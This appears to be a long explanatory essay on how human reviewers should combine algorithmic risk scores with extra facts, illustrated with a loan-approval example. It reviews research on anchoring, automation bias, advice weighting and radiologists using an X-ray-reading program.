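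A single loan officer can't carry out such a test. Unless the modellers report that the formula handles some input badly, the officer should assume that the score has accounted for the inputs. The officer still needs the inputs to spot errors and to recognise, for example, that an income of $36,000 is a large rise from last year's $24,000.

### The combination rule

The rule for combining a score with a new fact is easiest to state in *odds*, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. Take a riskier version of the loan case, in which the applicant's score is 30% and everything else is as before. Of 1,000 borrowers with her inputs, 300 default and 700 repay, so the odds of default are 3/7. The officer multiplies these odds by a *likelihood ratio*, which measures how common the new fact is among defaulters compared with repayers:

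new odds = odds from the score × (share of defaulters with the fact ÷ share of repayers with the fact)

Both shares must come from people with the same inputs as the applicant. Suppose that 10% of the defaulters among them had a contract like hers and 30% of the repayers did. The contract is one third as common among defaulters, so the likelihood ratio is 1/3:

3/7 × 1/3 = 1/7

Odds of 1/7 mean one default for every seven repayments, which is a 1/8 or 12.5% chance of default. Counting people gives the same answer, since 30 of the 300 defaulters and 210 of the 700 repayers had such a contract, and 30 out of 240 is 12.5%. Her chance of default is now below the 15% cut-off, so the officer should grant the loan.

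Suppose the officer also considers that the applicant earned very little last year. Among borrowers in general, pay that low might be twice as common among defaulters as among repayers. If the officer therefore doubles the odds of default, they become 2/7, a chance of about 22%, and the officer refuses the loan. This is *double counting*, adjusting for a fact that the score already reflects. Everyone with her inputs earned what she earned, so low pay is equally common among the defaulters and repayers in that group, and its likelihood ratio is 1.

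Double counting can also be partial. A landlord's letter praising the applicant's punctual rent payments might be strong evidence among borrowers at large, but it is probably much weaker among people with the same payment record as hers, since the record already shows that they pay on time. Contextual facts can also overlap with one another. If the new employer writes to confirm the contract, the officer should not multiply by 1/3 again and lower the chance of default to 4.5%, because the employer's letter and the contract are evidence of the same job.

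In practice, the officer has to estimate the likelihood ratio, because nobody will supply the figure of 1/3. If the bank had kept records of which applicants had new contracts and how they repaid, it could have made contracts an input. But the estimate can be rough because, as Good pointed out, people can combine inequalities about the strength of evidence with inequalities about odds. To get from 30% to below 15%, the officer only needs to judge that the likelihood ratio is less than 7/17, or about 0.41. This means judging whether a contract like this is at least two and a half times as common among people who repay as among people who don't. That is still hard, but it is a better question than what to make of the contract.

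### Broken legs, vivid details, allegations and forbidden facts

The best-known example of a fact that should overrule a formula comes from psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. A formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, or odds of 9 to 1, and then somebody learns that the professor has just broken a leg. If fresh fractures are a hundredth as common among cinema-goers as among people who stay at home, the chance falls to about 8%. If they are a thousandth as common, it falls below 1%. The prediction changes either way, so nobody needs an accurate likelihood ratio to correct it.

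The Dutch authority's warehouse worker with a dental appointment is a case of this kind, but the new contract is not. If its likelihood ratio is 1/3, the officer should lend, but if it is 1/2, the chance of default is almost 18% and the officer should refuse. Meehl's example is a good reason to let people override formulas when a fact is nearly decisive. It gives much less support to overrides based on moderately favourable facts, which are probably far more common. The many comparisons of human and statistical prediction are mostly about whether people can be trusted with such facts.

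A vivid detail with no predictive value should have no effect. Suppose the applicant mentions that she restores old radios. If, among applicants with her inputs, radio restorers are as common among defaulters as among repayers, the likelihood ratio is 1 and her chance of default stays at 12.5%. But such details often do affect people's predictions. In 1981, Nisbett, Zukier and Lemley reported a *dilution effect*, in which adding uninformative facts about a person made predictions less extreme than they were on the informative facts alone. An officer subject to this effect might find the contract less persuasive after hearing about the radios, and raise the estimate back up to 16%.

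Psychologists disagree about what causes the dilution effect. Peters and Rothbart, in *Typicality Can Create, Eliminate, and Reverse the Dilution Effect*, argue from two experiments that extra details change how typical of a category someone seems, and that details which make the person seem typical can strengthen a prediction instead of weakening it. *The conversational basis for the dilution effect* attributes part of the effect to a habit from conversation, where people assume that whatever somebody chooses to tell them is relevant. *Inference, Not Dilution in the Dilution Effect* uses simple visual judgements, in which participants estimated likelihood ratios directly, to question whether people combine evidence wrongly at all. If the conversational explanation is even partly right, banks should be careful about what they put in a file, because an officer will reasonably assume the bank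 thinks each item is important.

An unverified allegation is harder, because the officer does not know whether the fact is true. Suppose an anonymous caller says that the applicant forged her contract. Schurz notes that uncertain evidence calls for a rule named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, which averages the two possibilities:

chance of default = chance if genuine × probability that it is genuine + chance if forged × probability that it is forged

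Her chance of default is 12.5% if the contract is genuine and, say, 50% if she forged it. An officer who thinks there is a one-in-five chance that she forged it should estimate her risk at 0.8 × 12.5% + 0.2 × 50% = 20%, and refuse the loan. The estimate passes the cut-off once the probability of forgery exceeds one in 15. The officer may therefore be wrong to ignore the call, but would certainly go too far by treating the forgery as established. Ringing the employer would probably settle the matter in five minutes, and Good's proof supports checking when it takes so little time.

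The law forbids decision-makers to use some facts that predict the outcome. The statistician Dennis Lindley, whom Taroni and colleagues quote, thought in 1985 that cost should be the only reason to exclude evidence from a trial. English law at the time did not let a court treat a defendant's bad character as evidence of guilt. Lindley said the rule needed reconsidering, but he allowed that the theory might have left something out. It can leave out fairness between people. In Schurz's factory, a manager who used sex to predict strength would hire better workers on average but would also turn away strong women in favour of weaker men.

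Schurz proposes collecting more information of the right sort. If the factory tests everyone's strength, it no longer needs to consider their sex, and the requirement of total evidence no longer conflicts with the ban on discrimination. He concedes that the two do conflict when no such test is available. A reviewer in that position has to leave out a fact that would improve the prediction. The regulators' phrase must therefore mean all the relevant information that the reviewer may lawfully use, which will sometimes make the estimate less accurate.

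### Individual justice

All of this assumes that the reviewer is there to make better predictions. Reuben Binns, who co-wrote the ICO's 2019 posts, has given a different reason for involving a person. In *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, Binns (2019) discusses the ideal of *individual justice*, which holds that people deserve to be assessed on their own qualities and circumstances, not on generalisations about others. He traces it to Aristotle's remark that some matters cannot be judged correctly in general terms, and notes that German lawyers call it *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

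Binns argues that a model cannot satisfy this ideal because it gives the same result to everyone with the same inputs. Adding inputs makes the groups of people who get the same result smaller, but each person's result still depends on how similar people behaved. A human reviewer can look at facts that are not among the algorithm's inputs and reason about mitigating circumstances in ways an algorithm could not. Binns therefore says the reviewer "may be able to serve the aim of individual justice".

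One reply is that the loan officer generalises too. The officer thinks better of the applicant because people with steady jobs tend to repay, and the combination rule makes this explicit by comparing defaulters with repayers. The contract only places the applicant in a smaller group. If it is unjust to judge people by what others did, then the officer's judgment is also unjust, even though it uses better data. Officials also don't always treat cases individually when they are free to. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms? (2026)* cites a 2001 analysis by Dhami and Ayton that modelled British bail decisions as short chains of yes-or-no questions.

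Jorgensen (2021), in *Algorithms and the Individual in Criminal Law*, takes the reply further. She observes that statistical tools can tailor a decision very closely to a person, and that a more personalised decision is not necessarily fairer. On her account, the right to be treated as an individual is a claim to a fair share of the burdens and benefits of the rule of law. This right permits statistical prediction in principle, on two conditions. People must be able to know which facts count against them and act to avoid them, and any burdens they can't avoid must be fairly distributed or bring those same people a greater benefit. Her test is strict enough to rule out the most common uses of risk tools in bail decisions. But it restricts which facts a person or an algorithm may use, and does not require a reviewer to gather more.

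Binns's argument is strongest where the decision is not a prediction. How much someone deserves to suffer for a crime, or whether an illness excuses a missed deadline, depends on what that person did and why. A reviewer cannot answer such questions from statistics about other people. Sentencing involves many of these questions and a loan decision may involve few, so individual justice is a much stronger reason for human judgement in a court than in a bank.

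### What "all" can mean when time is short

No reviewer can consider every fact that might shift a probability slightly. Suppes (1966), in *Probabilistic Inference and the Concept of Total Evidence*, pointed out that even scientists often estimate quantities from only part of their experimental data, because using all of it would be too unwieldy. He took the variety of such cases as a sign that something was wrong with Carnap's ideal. A milder conclusion is that the principle should take into account the effort of gathering evidence, and Taroni and colleagues state it with that qualification.

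The loan case shows how small the benefit of seeking more information can be. If the bank refuses all 1,000 applicants with a score of 30%, it earns nothing. If it asks about new jobs and lends to the 240 who have contracts, 210 repay. The 30 defaults cost as much as 170 repaid loans bring in, so the bank gains the profit on 40 loans. That averages 4% of the profit on one repaid loan for each applicant asked. A bank that cared only about profit should not ask if asking costs more than that. A public agency, or a bank that gave weight to the 210 people who would otherwise go without a loan, should be willing to spend more.

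Whether it is worth looking for more information also depends on the score. At 60%, a contract with a likelihood ratio of 1/3 would lower the chance of default only to 33%, so asking about contracts could not change the decision. This suggests that reviewers should spend most of their time on cases near the cut-off, as lenders do when they send a band of scores to a person. It also makes the hiring managers in the ICO's case study seem less lazy, since a red candidate's answers may seldom have changed the result. But a fact like the broken leg can overturn an extreme score, so reviewers with limited time could reasonably check every case quickly for such facts and read the cases near the cut-off more closely. This probably would not satisfy the ICO, which wants meaningful involvement in the decision about every candidate.

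"All relevant information" can then sensibly mean any information that has a realistic chance of changing the decision, that the reviewer may lawfully use, and that the reviewer could obtain without spending more time or money than the stakes justify. People can still argue about how this definition applies to each case, but it gives the reviewer a point at which to stop looking for more.

### Four ways to go wrong

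In the loan case with a score of 30%, a well-informed officer would estimate a 12.5% chance of default and lend. An officer can fail to do so in four ways:

- *Not looking.* The officer does not seek out or read relevant information that was available at a reasonable cost. The contract stays in its envelope, and the estimate stays at 30%.
- *Looking without using.* The officer reads the information, but the estimate and the decision would have been the same whatever it contained. The officer reads the contract, files it and still works from 30%.
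- *Combining wrongly.* The information changes the estimate by the wrong amount or in the wrong direction. Double counting belongs here, and so do dilution and anchoring on the score. The officer who counts low pay again arrives at 22%.
- *Reweighting the aims.* Seeing the score makes the predicted outcome matter more, or less, compared with the other aims of the decision. The officer correctly estimates 12.5%, but with a default score on the screen becomes more worried about losses than the bank's policy warrants, and refuses anyone above 10%.

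Reading a fact without using it should be distinguished from combining it wrongly with the score, although it could count as an extreme case of that, with an adjustment of zero. Showing officers how to estimate a likelihood ratio may help those who adjust badly, but it won't help those who have stopped trying to adjust. An officer who reads a fact and rightly concludes that it makes no difference has not failed.

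All four officers refuse the loan, so the bank would record four identical decisions that match the recommendation. To tell which failure occurred, a researcher has to know what the officer read, what chance of default the officer estimated afterwards, and what chance the officer would have accepted without seeing a score.

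## Anchoring on a score and looking at less

An officer who has seen a score of 30% may read the whole file and still settle on an estimate too close to 30%. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described this effect in 1974. They had people spin a wheel rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Each person said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was above or below that number, and then estimated the percentage. People who had spun 10 guessed 25% on average, and people who had spun 65 guessed 45%.

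A number's influence on a judgment counts as *anchoring* only to the extent that it exceeds what the information in the number justifies. The wheel carried no information about the United Nations, so all of its influence was anchoring. The meta-analysis *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* pools 2,601 results and finds an average effect of about 0.8 standard deviations, which remains large after a correction for unpublished weak results. The effect shrinks or disappears when people see a number but nobody asks them to compare it with anything. That exception offers little protection to a reviewer like the bank officer, because the bank shows the officer the score to use in the decision.

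### When moving towards a score is a mistake

Unlike the wheel, a score usually tells the reviewer something, so moving towards it is often right. Researchers measure the movement as the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (score − first estimate)

Suppose an officer first estimates a 10% chance of default, sees the score of 30%, and moves to 18%. The officer has moved 8 of the 20 points toward the score, so the weight of advice is 0.4. If the officer's 10% took account of the applicant's new contract, the well-informed estimate is 12.5% and the right weight is about 0.13. If there was no contract and the officer just liked the applicant, the right estimate is 30% and the right weight is 1. The same move is far too large in the first case and too small in the second, so the weight of advice can't by itself show that anyone anchored.

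Researchers have tried three ways round this problem:

- They can use a number that people know is random. Any pull is then anchoring, but the result may not carry over to scores that people have reason to trust.
- They can raise or lower a real score at random and leave the rest of the case alone. This shows how much of an error in the score reaches the decision. But people who don't know about the change may be sensible to trust the score.
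- They can change the order, so that some people judge the case before they see the score. Everyone ends up with the same information, so any difference between the groups' final answers comes from the procedure. Outcomes are still needed to tell which group did better.

Englich (2006), in *Blind or Biased?*, describes an experiment she ran with Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack. Junior lawyers with some courtroom experience read about a woman who had stolen from a supermarket for the twelfth time. They threw dice to determine the prosecutor's sentencing demand and wrote the result on their questionnaires. The experimenters had loaded the dice to give either three or nine months. Participants chose an average sentence of about five months after rolling a three and about eight months after rolling a nine, although 79% of them said the number was irrelevant to their decision.

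Practising judges and prosecutors, averaging 13 years of experience, also gave higher sentences after a higher demand when the experimenters told them the demand was random. In related experiments, specialists in criminal law felt more certain of their sentences than other lawyers, but the anchor affected their sentences just as much. Anchoring may have more influence on sentences than on estimates of default, because a sentence cannot be checked against an outcome. Still, these results make it hard to argue that professional training protects reviewers from anchoring.

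In 2019, Vaccaro and Waldo altered the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that many American courts use to predict reoffending. Online workers read the profiles of 40 real defendants from Florida and gave each a risk score. One group saw COMPAS scores lowered by three points, and another saw scores raised by three, within a ten-point scale. The first group's own scores averaged 3.88 and the second group's averaged 5.96. The displayed scores differed by at most six points, so at least a third of that difference carried over into the workers' own scores.

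The workers had no reason to suspect that the scores were false, so some of this movement was reasonable. But the experiment is discouraging for a court that relies on people to catch a score that is three points wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same researchers, real COMPAS scores did not improve people's yes-or-no predictions. People were right 54.2% of the time without the score and 51.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance, while COMPAS alone was right 65% of the time.

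*When Are Two Lists Better than One?* (2023) formally models an algorithm that draws up a shortlist and a person who picks from it. In the extreme case, where the person treats the algorithm's ranking as the truth, the pair is always less accurate than the algorithm alone, however good either of them is, because the person adds no new information but still makes mistakes in choosing.

### Whether it helps to judge first

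Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), in *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions*, tested whether it matters if people see an algorithm's score before or after making their own prediction. They paid 531 online workers to predict whether offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania would be rearrested within three years. Each participant read 40 short profiles and saw a statistical model's score for 25 of them. About half saw the score together with the profile. The others first gave a probability and a yes-or-no prediction, then saw the score and could revise both.

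| | Score shown with the profile | Own answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance from the score before seeing it | not recorded | 18.8 points |
| Average distance from the score at the end | 16.1 points | 13.3 points |
| Final yes-or-no predictions that were correct | 57.4% | 57.6% |

People who saw the score at the outset ended up further from it than people who answered first and then saw it. Anchoring should have brought them closer, so Fogliato and colleagues concluded that there was none. One possible reason for the result is that inviting people to revise an answer encourages them to change it. Participants who answered first said they had revised their probabilities in 59% of cases, compared with 36% in the other group.

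Moving closer to the score was also reasonable in this experiment, because the model had all the facts in the profile and some others, and it was right about 66% of the time. Participants would have earned more by copying it. Those who answered before seeing the score gave it an average weight of only 0.37, and they seldom changed a yes-or-no prediction to match it. This may help explain why the COMPAS scores moved people's ratings without improving their predictions. But the Pennsylvania experiment is weak evidence about an officer who has a full file and a fact that the score lacks, because no participant had anything like the loan applicant's contract, and people typically spent about ten seconds on each assessment.

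Other researchers have reached different conclusions about order. Fogliato and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Green and Chen in which people who answered first made better predictions. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the Pennsylvania data and found a difference there too. They compared the participants with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own prediction and the score's prediction, and chooses the better of the two predictions as often as the evidence allows. They then divided the participants' shortfall into two parts:

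shortfall = reliance loss + discrimination loss

*Reliance loss* comes from following the score too often or too rarely. *Discrimination loss*, which doesn't refer to prejudice here, comes from following it in the wrong cases. Suppose an officer disagrees with the score about 100 applicants and would do best to follow it for 70 of them. If the officer follows it for only 40, but picks the 40 where the score has the greatest advantage, there is a reliance loss but no discrimination loss. Following it for 70 applicants picked at random causes only a discrimination loss.

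People who answered first had a smaller reliance loss, meaning they came closer to following the score the right number of times, but a slightly larger discrimination loss, meaning they were no better at telling when it was wrong. This comparison is somewhat uncertain because it depends on what each person would have predicted alone, which only the group that answered first recorded for the same cases. Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Those people followed the AI too often, but this explained little of their shortfall, most of which came from following it on the wrong questions. A bank that monitors only how often its officers override the score would miss a problem like that.

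These results are relevant to judge-first review, in which the reviewer records a judgement before seeing the score. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses the first answers from the Pennsylvania experiment to argue for combining the reviewer's judgement and the algorithm's independently.

### Stopping too soon, or remembering the wrong things

Tversky and Kahneman's own explanation was *insufficient adjustment*. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it only until they reach a value that seems acceptable. Suppose the officer concludes from the contract that the applicant's chance of default is between 8% and 18%. An officer who works down from a score of 30% stops at 18% and refuses the loan. Without a starting point, the same officer might have chosen 13% and granted the loan.

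If people stop adjusting because it takes effort, more time should help. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) with 47 online workers who predicted whether students would pass a course. The participants practised on 15 students and learned that an AI's predictions were 85% accurate. They then judged 36 more students, each described by ten facts, with the AI's prediction in view. The researchers had reversed eight correct predictions for students they expected participants to be able to judge for themselves. Participants had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student and could not move on early. They rejected 48% of the reversed predictions at 10 seconds and 67% at 25 seconds.

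Even with the most time, people accepted a third of the planted errors. Extra time also did little to help them catch the AI's own errors. The AI got seven of the other 28 predictions wrong, but people disagreed with only about a tenth of those 28 at every time limit. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people more time when the AI was less confident. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, although people who also saw the AI's confidence were better at rejecting its wrong, low-confidence predictions.

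More time could help even if it doesn't increase adjustment, because ten facts are a lot to read in ten seconds. The psychological evidence for giving people more time is also weaker than it once seemed. Rastogi and colleagues relied on earlier findings by Epley and Gilovich that people adjust less when their minds are busy. Röseler, Bögler and colleagues (2024) repeated that work in *Need for Cognition, Cognitive Load, and Forewarning do not Moderate Anchoring Effects* and found that neither a busy mind nor a warning changed the size of the anchoring effect.

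Strack and Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism, *selective accessibility*, in *Explaining the enigmatic anchoring effect* (1997). When people consider whether an anchor could be correct, they call to mind facts that would fit it. Those facts are easier to remember when they make their own estimate, so the estimate moves towards the anchor. A loan officer who asks whether 30% could be right may think of the applicant's low pay and short time in her job. The contract doesn't fit 30% well, so it may not come to mind, even though the officer read it five minutes earlier.

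This mechanism would narrow the evidence a reviewer considers without the reviewer noticing. It would also make the reviewer more likely to count the same facts twice, because the facts that fit a score best are often the inputs that produced it.

There is some direct evidence for selective accessibility among lawyers. *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), the original report of the dice experiment, includes a further study in which legal professionals compared the case with a sentencing demand, then sorted words on a screen into incriminating and exculpatory arguments. They recognised the incriminating arguments faster after a high demand than after a low one. But how quickly somebody recognises a word is only an indirect sign of what they weigh when passing sentence. Later attempts to replicate anchoring experiments have also supported insufficient adjustment more than rival explanations.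 Selective accessibility is therefore a plausible but not an established account of how a score could narrow a reviewer's thinking.

If a single number steers a reviewer's thinking, other numbers might counteract it. Englich reports that a prosecutor's demand stopped affecting sentences when participants heard the defence's demand first. Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues, who carried out a meta-analysis of anchoring in legal decisions, suggest in a passage quoted by Palo Alto University that several prominent numbers in a case seem to limit the effect. If a bank had the default rates among borrowers with new contracts, it could try showing them to officers beside the score.

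### What people open and what their eyes pass over

In all these experiments, participants already had the facts in front of them, but a loan officer may have to open an envelope or click on a second screen to see them. To find out whether people do this, researchers have to record what they open or where they look.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*, recorded what 24 people checked while supervising a simulated process control system. An automated aid diagnosed faults, and participants generally called up too few of the readings they needed to verify each diagnosis. When the aid eventually gave a false diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who had checked least. But not everyone who checked too little followed it, so incomplete checking indicates only a risk of error.

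Some people do check and follow the aid anyway. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports two further experiments on supervising an automated system, in which people came to follow a wrong diagnosis in three ways. Some had not checked all the relevant readings. Some had seen readings that contradicted the aid and discounted them. Others had called up the contradictory readings without taking in what they showed, which the researchers compared to looking without seeing. Requiring the loan officer to open every document might help with the first form of automation bias. It would do nothing for an officer who reads the contract but dismisses it because he assumes the score is more reliable, or who turns its pages while thinking about the next case.

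Englich describes another case in which people recognised relevant information but did not seem to use it. In an experiment with Rost, she gave legal professionals either three strong arguments for the defence or three weak ones, along with a high or low sentencing demand from the prosecutor. The prosecutor's demand affected the sentences they chose, but the strength of the defence's arguments had no detectable effect, even though participants could tell the strong arguments from the weak ones when asked.

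Eye movements show more directly what people look at. In *When and Why Might a Computer-Aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?* (2012), Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe recorded the eye movements of 47 people without medical training as they searched for targets hidden in noisy images, a simplified version of a radiologist's task. For some of them, a program marked 75% of the targets and 10% of the distracting shapes. People with the marks looked at a smaller share of the image than people without them. In the first of the two experiments, the marks improved performance overall, but people who had them missed unmarked targets more often than people who had no marks.

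In the second experiment, the program helped people identify a target instead of showing where one might be. They again looked at less of the image, but this time they did not miss significantly more of the unmarked targets. Looking at less is therefore not always a failure, since it saves effort and any harm depends on what is in the part nobody inspects.

### Noticing the unusual case

People can also miss a fact in plain view because there is too much else to read. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people in total estimated the prices of New York flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat and the same predicted price. Some also saw how the model calculated the price, including how many dollars it added for each bathroom or square foot. The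 model used all eight facts in some versions and only two in others.

Most of the flats were ordinary, but the last two in the first experiment had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model priced them much too high. The researchers expected the presentation of the model to matter but did not predict in which direction. People who saw the calculation were worse than other participants at correcting these two prices. They were better at predicting what a simple model would do, but this did not help them spot when it went wrong.

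The third and fourth experiments suggest why. When people estimated the price before seeing the model, those who later saw its workings were better at correcting its errors than their counterparts in the first two experiments. When the researchers added a line of text pointing out that a flat had an unusual layout, the disadvantage of seeing the calculation almost disappeared. Most likely, the extra detail had kept people from noticing the bathrooms. But the researchers didn't track anyone's eyes, and pointing out a fact also implies that it matters, so the added line could have helped people who had noticed the layout but hadn't considered it important.

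This result is a problem for the rules that Green collected, under which a reviewer should both understand how the algorithm reaches its results and consider all the relevant information. A screen that helps with the first can hinder the second. The Dutch authority's warning about overwhelming reviewers with data also applies to data about the algorithm. Flagging unusual cases is a promising alternative, but it works only for oddities that the system can recognise, such as a flat with three bathrooms and one bedroom, so it would miss a contract that nobody had entered into the system.

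### Whether training removes automation bias

The 2010 research review found that training does not prevent automation bias, but individual experiments show that it can reduce some errors. In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues taught some participants about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. These participants were less likely to follow a wrong instruction (an error of commission), but they made as many errors of omission as the others. This makes sense if training teaches people to question the advice in front of them, because errors of omission happen when the system gives no advice.

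Seeing failures seems to make people check more carefully than a warning does. Bahner and her colleagues showed some participants a few of the aid's failures during training, and these participants checked its later diagnoses more thoroughly than those who were only told that it could fail. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch likewise found that a failure changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct diagnoses did. A bank could apply this by including some files with known errors in its officers' training.

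Written warnings have done little to help. In Vaccaro and Waldo's first experiment, the third group saw the COMPAS scores with a caution, based on wording from the Wisconsin Supreme Court, that studies suggest such scores may disproportionately classify minority offenders as high-risk. This group was right 53.5% of the time, not significantly different from the accuracy of the group that saw the scores without the caution. On this evidence, the awareness of over-reliance that the EU's AI Act calls for will not achieve much alone.

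### Advice from a language model

Unlike a bare score, a language model's answer usually comes with reasons. If selective accessibility is right, a person who sees a score has to think of facts that fit it, whereas a model's answer already includes such facts. An officer who reads three fluent paragraphs on why an applicant will default may feel that the file has been considered thoroughly, even though the paragraphs leave out the contract.

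In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The doctors worked through six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. Half received sound advice on every case, while the other half received advice containing deliberate errors on three of them. The first group averaged about 85% for diagnostic reasoning, and the second about 73%.

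Training had not made these doctors immune to bad advice. But the experiment had no group working without advice, so part of the gap may exist because sound advice helped the first group. It also had no untrained group, so the training may have prevented an even larger drop.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) compared people who could consult a chat assistant with people who worked alone. Participants solved puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer but can be solved with a little thought. The researchers had secretly instructed the assistant to be right on some puzzles and wrong on others. People with access to the assistant consulted it on more than half of the puzzles. In the first of three experiments, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than that of people working alone when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Access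 to the assistant also made people more confident, even after its errors. Paying participants for correct answers and giving them immediate feedback improved performance, but accuracy still depended on whether the assistant was right.

These participants could have discovered that the assistant was wrong by working through the puzzle in front of them, without any further documents. Their errors are therefore hard to attribute to missing information.

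The researchers planted the errors in both experiments, so the results show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often current models give it. Newer models make fewer mistakes, which helps in most cases, but reviewers will also see fewer of the failures that led people to check more in the process control experiments.

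## Whether people use information the algorithm lacks

In most of the experiments on anchoring, participants had no information about a case that the algorithm lacked. A loan officer who does have such information, such as an applicant's new employment contract, can improve on the algorithm's score if the officer uses it correctly.

### Why no single weight suits every case

Suppose an officer's own estimate is 10% and the score is 30%. If the officer's estimate is based on the new contract, the right weight of advice is about 0.13, which gives a final estimate of about 13%. If it is based on payslips that the score already reflects, the right weight is 1, and the final estimate should be 30%. Averaging the two to get 20% would be too high in the first case and too low in the second.

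The right decisions are to lend to the applicant with the contract and refuse the other, but no fixed weight produces both. With a weight of 0.25 or less, the officer's final estimate is at or below the bank's 15% cut-off for both applicants, so the officer lends to both, and with any higher weight the officer refuses both.

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) report an online experiment in which people predicted demand for 20 products with access to an algorithm's predictions. Participants tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using much the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong call this *naive advice weighting*. Participants followed the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't, which raised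 their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

People may struggle partly because they don't know what a prediction already reflects. In a second experiment, participants who could see which facts the algorithm used made 25% smaller errors. An officer's own figure of 10% also mixes the contract with a rough reading of the payslips, and only the contract is new to the algorithm. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* therefore proposes asking people how much the algorithm should adjust its prediction for what they alone know, instead of asking for their own forecast.

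A more recent experiment also found averaging. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, Liu and Sinchaisri (2026) had 69 people make forecasts about a city's services, see numerical advice and then revise. When the advice came from two AI sources, participants gave their own first forecast about a third of the weight. But this figure comes from one rule fitted across many rounds, so we can't tell from it whether people gave their first forecast more weight when it was based on better information.

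The average weight can hide a great deal. Donahue, Chouldechova and Kenthapadi (2022), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration*, give an invented medical example in which the person is better at half the cases and the algorithm at the other half:

| | Person's error alone | Algorithm's error alone | Weight on the person | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of cases | 1.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.44 |
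| Second half of cases | 0.35 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.46 |
| All cases | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

The person and the algorithm do better together than either does alone. If the person's weight were 0.5 in every case, the combined error would be about 0.63. If the two weights were swapped, the combined error would be 0.80, worse than either alone. The average weight is 0.5 in each arrangement.

In this model, combining the officer's estimate and the score with a fixed weight can never beat the better of the two, because the combined error is a weighted average of 0.75 and 0.50. With real estimates it can, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If the officer guesses ten points too low and the score is ten points too high, the average is exactly right. Averaging is therefore a reasonable defence against random error, which may be why people do it, but it handles private information badly.

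### Radiologists with and without a patient's history

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates the effect of a score from the effect of contextual information. They had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of various conditions. CheXpert, an image-reading program trained on about 224,000 X-rays, supplied its own probabilities.

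The program had only the X-ray. Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, which here consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. A cloudy patch on an X-ray might be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough points to pus from pneumonia, while cancer is more likely if there is no cough.

Radiologists assessed patients using the X-ray alone, or the X-ray with the program's probabilities, the patient's history, or both. The largest group, of 159, saw different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings to forget the earlier ones. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the program and then with it. Beforehand, everyone saw 50 example cases and learned that the program used only the X-ray.

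Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the opinions of five chest specialists. They counted a condition as present if the average probability the specialists gave it was above 50%. The main results concern two broad kinds of abnormality.

The history made radiologists more accurate, reducing the average distance between their probabilities and the specialists' verdict by 4%, or about one percentage point on a distance of 22. The program's probabilities did not significantly change their accuracy on average, although the program alone was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing those probabilities did bring the radiologists' own 18% closer to the program's, so they had not ignored it.

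If seeing the program's number had made radiologists neglect the history, the history should have helped them less when both were on the screen. Agarwal and colleagues found no significant difference. This gives some support to the view that reviewers use contextual information even when they can see a score, though an experiment can easily miss a moderate change in an effect of one percentage point. The specialists had also read the histories, so a misleading detail could have led them and the radiologists to the same wrong answer, which the experiment would have counted as accurate.

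The average effect of the program's advice was about zero because it helped in some cases and hurt in others. Radiologists did better with the advice when the program was confident that a condition was absent, and worse when it gave the condition an intermediate probability. The advice helped radiologists who had been unsure and made those who had been confident that nothing was wrong less accurate. Good proved that an ideal reasoner can't expect to do worse because of free evidence, so the radiologists must have been combining the evidence wrongly.

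### Counting the same X-ray twice

To find out how, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of the combination rule with two adjustable weights:

log odds after advice = *b* × log of the advice's likelihood ratio + *d* × log odds from the radiologist's own evidence

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication of odds into addition, so each weight measures how fully a radiologist uses one source. An ideal radiologist has *b* = *d* = 1 and calculates the likelihood ratio among patients with the same radiologist's evidence. Holding that evidence fixed matters because the program and the radiologist have looked at the same image.

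The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so radiologists gave the program's evidence far too little weight, which Agarwal and colleagues call *automation neglect*. The best-fitting version of the model also had radiologists treating the program's probability as independent of what they had seen themselves, and versions in which they allowed for the overlap fitted much worse.

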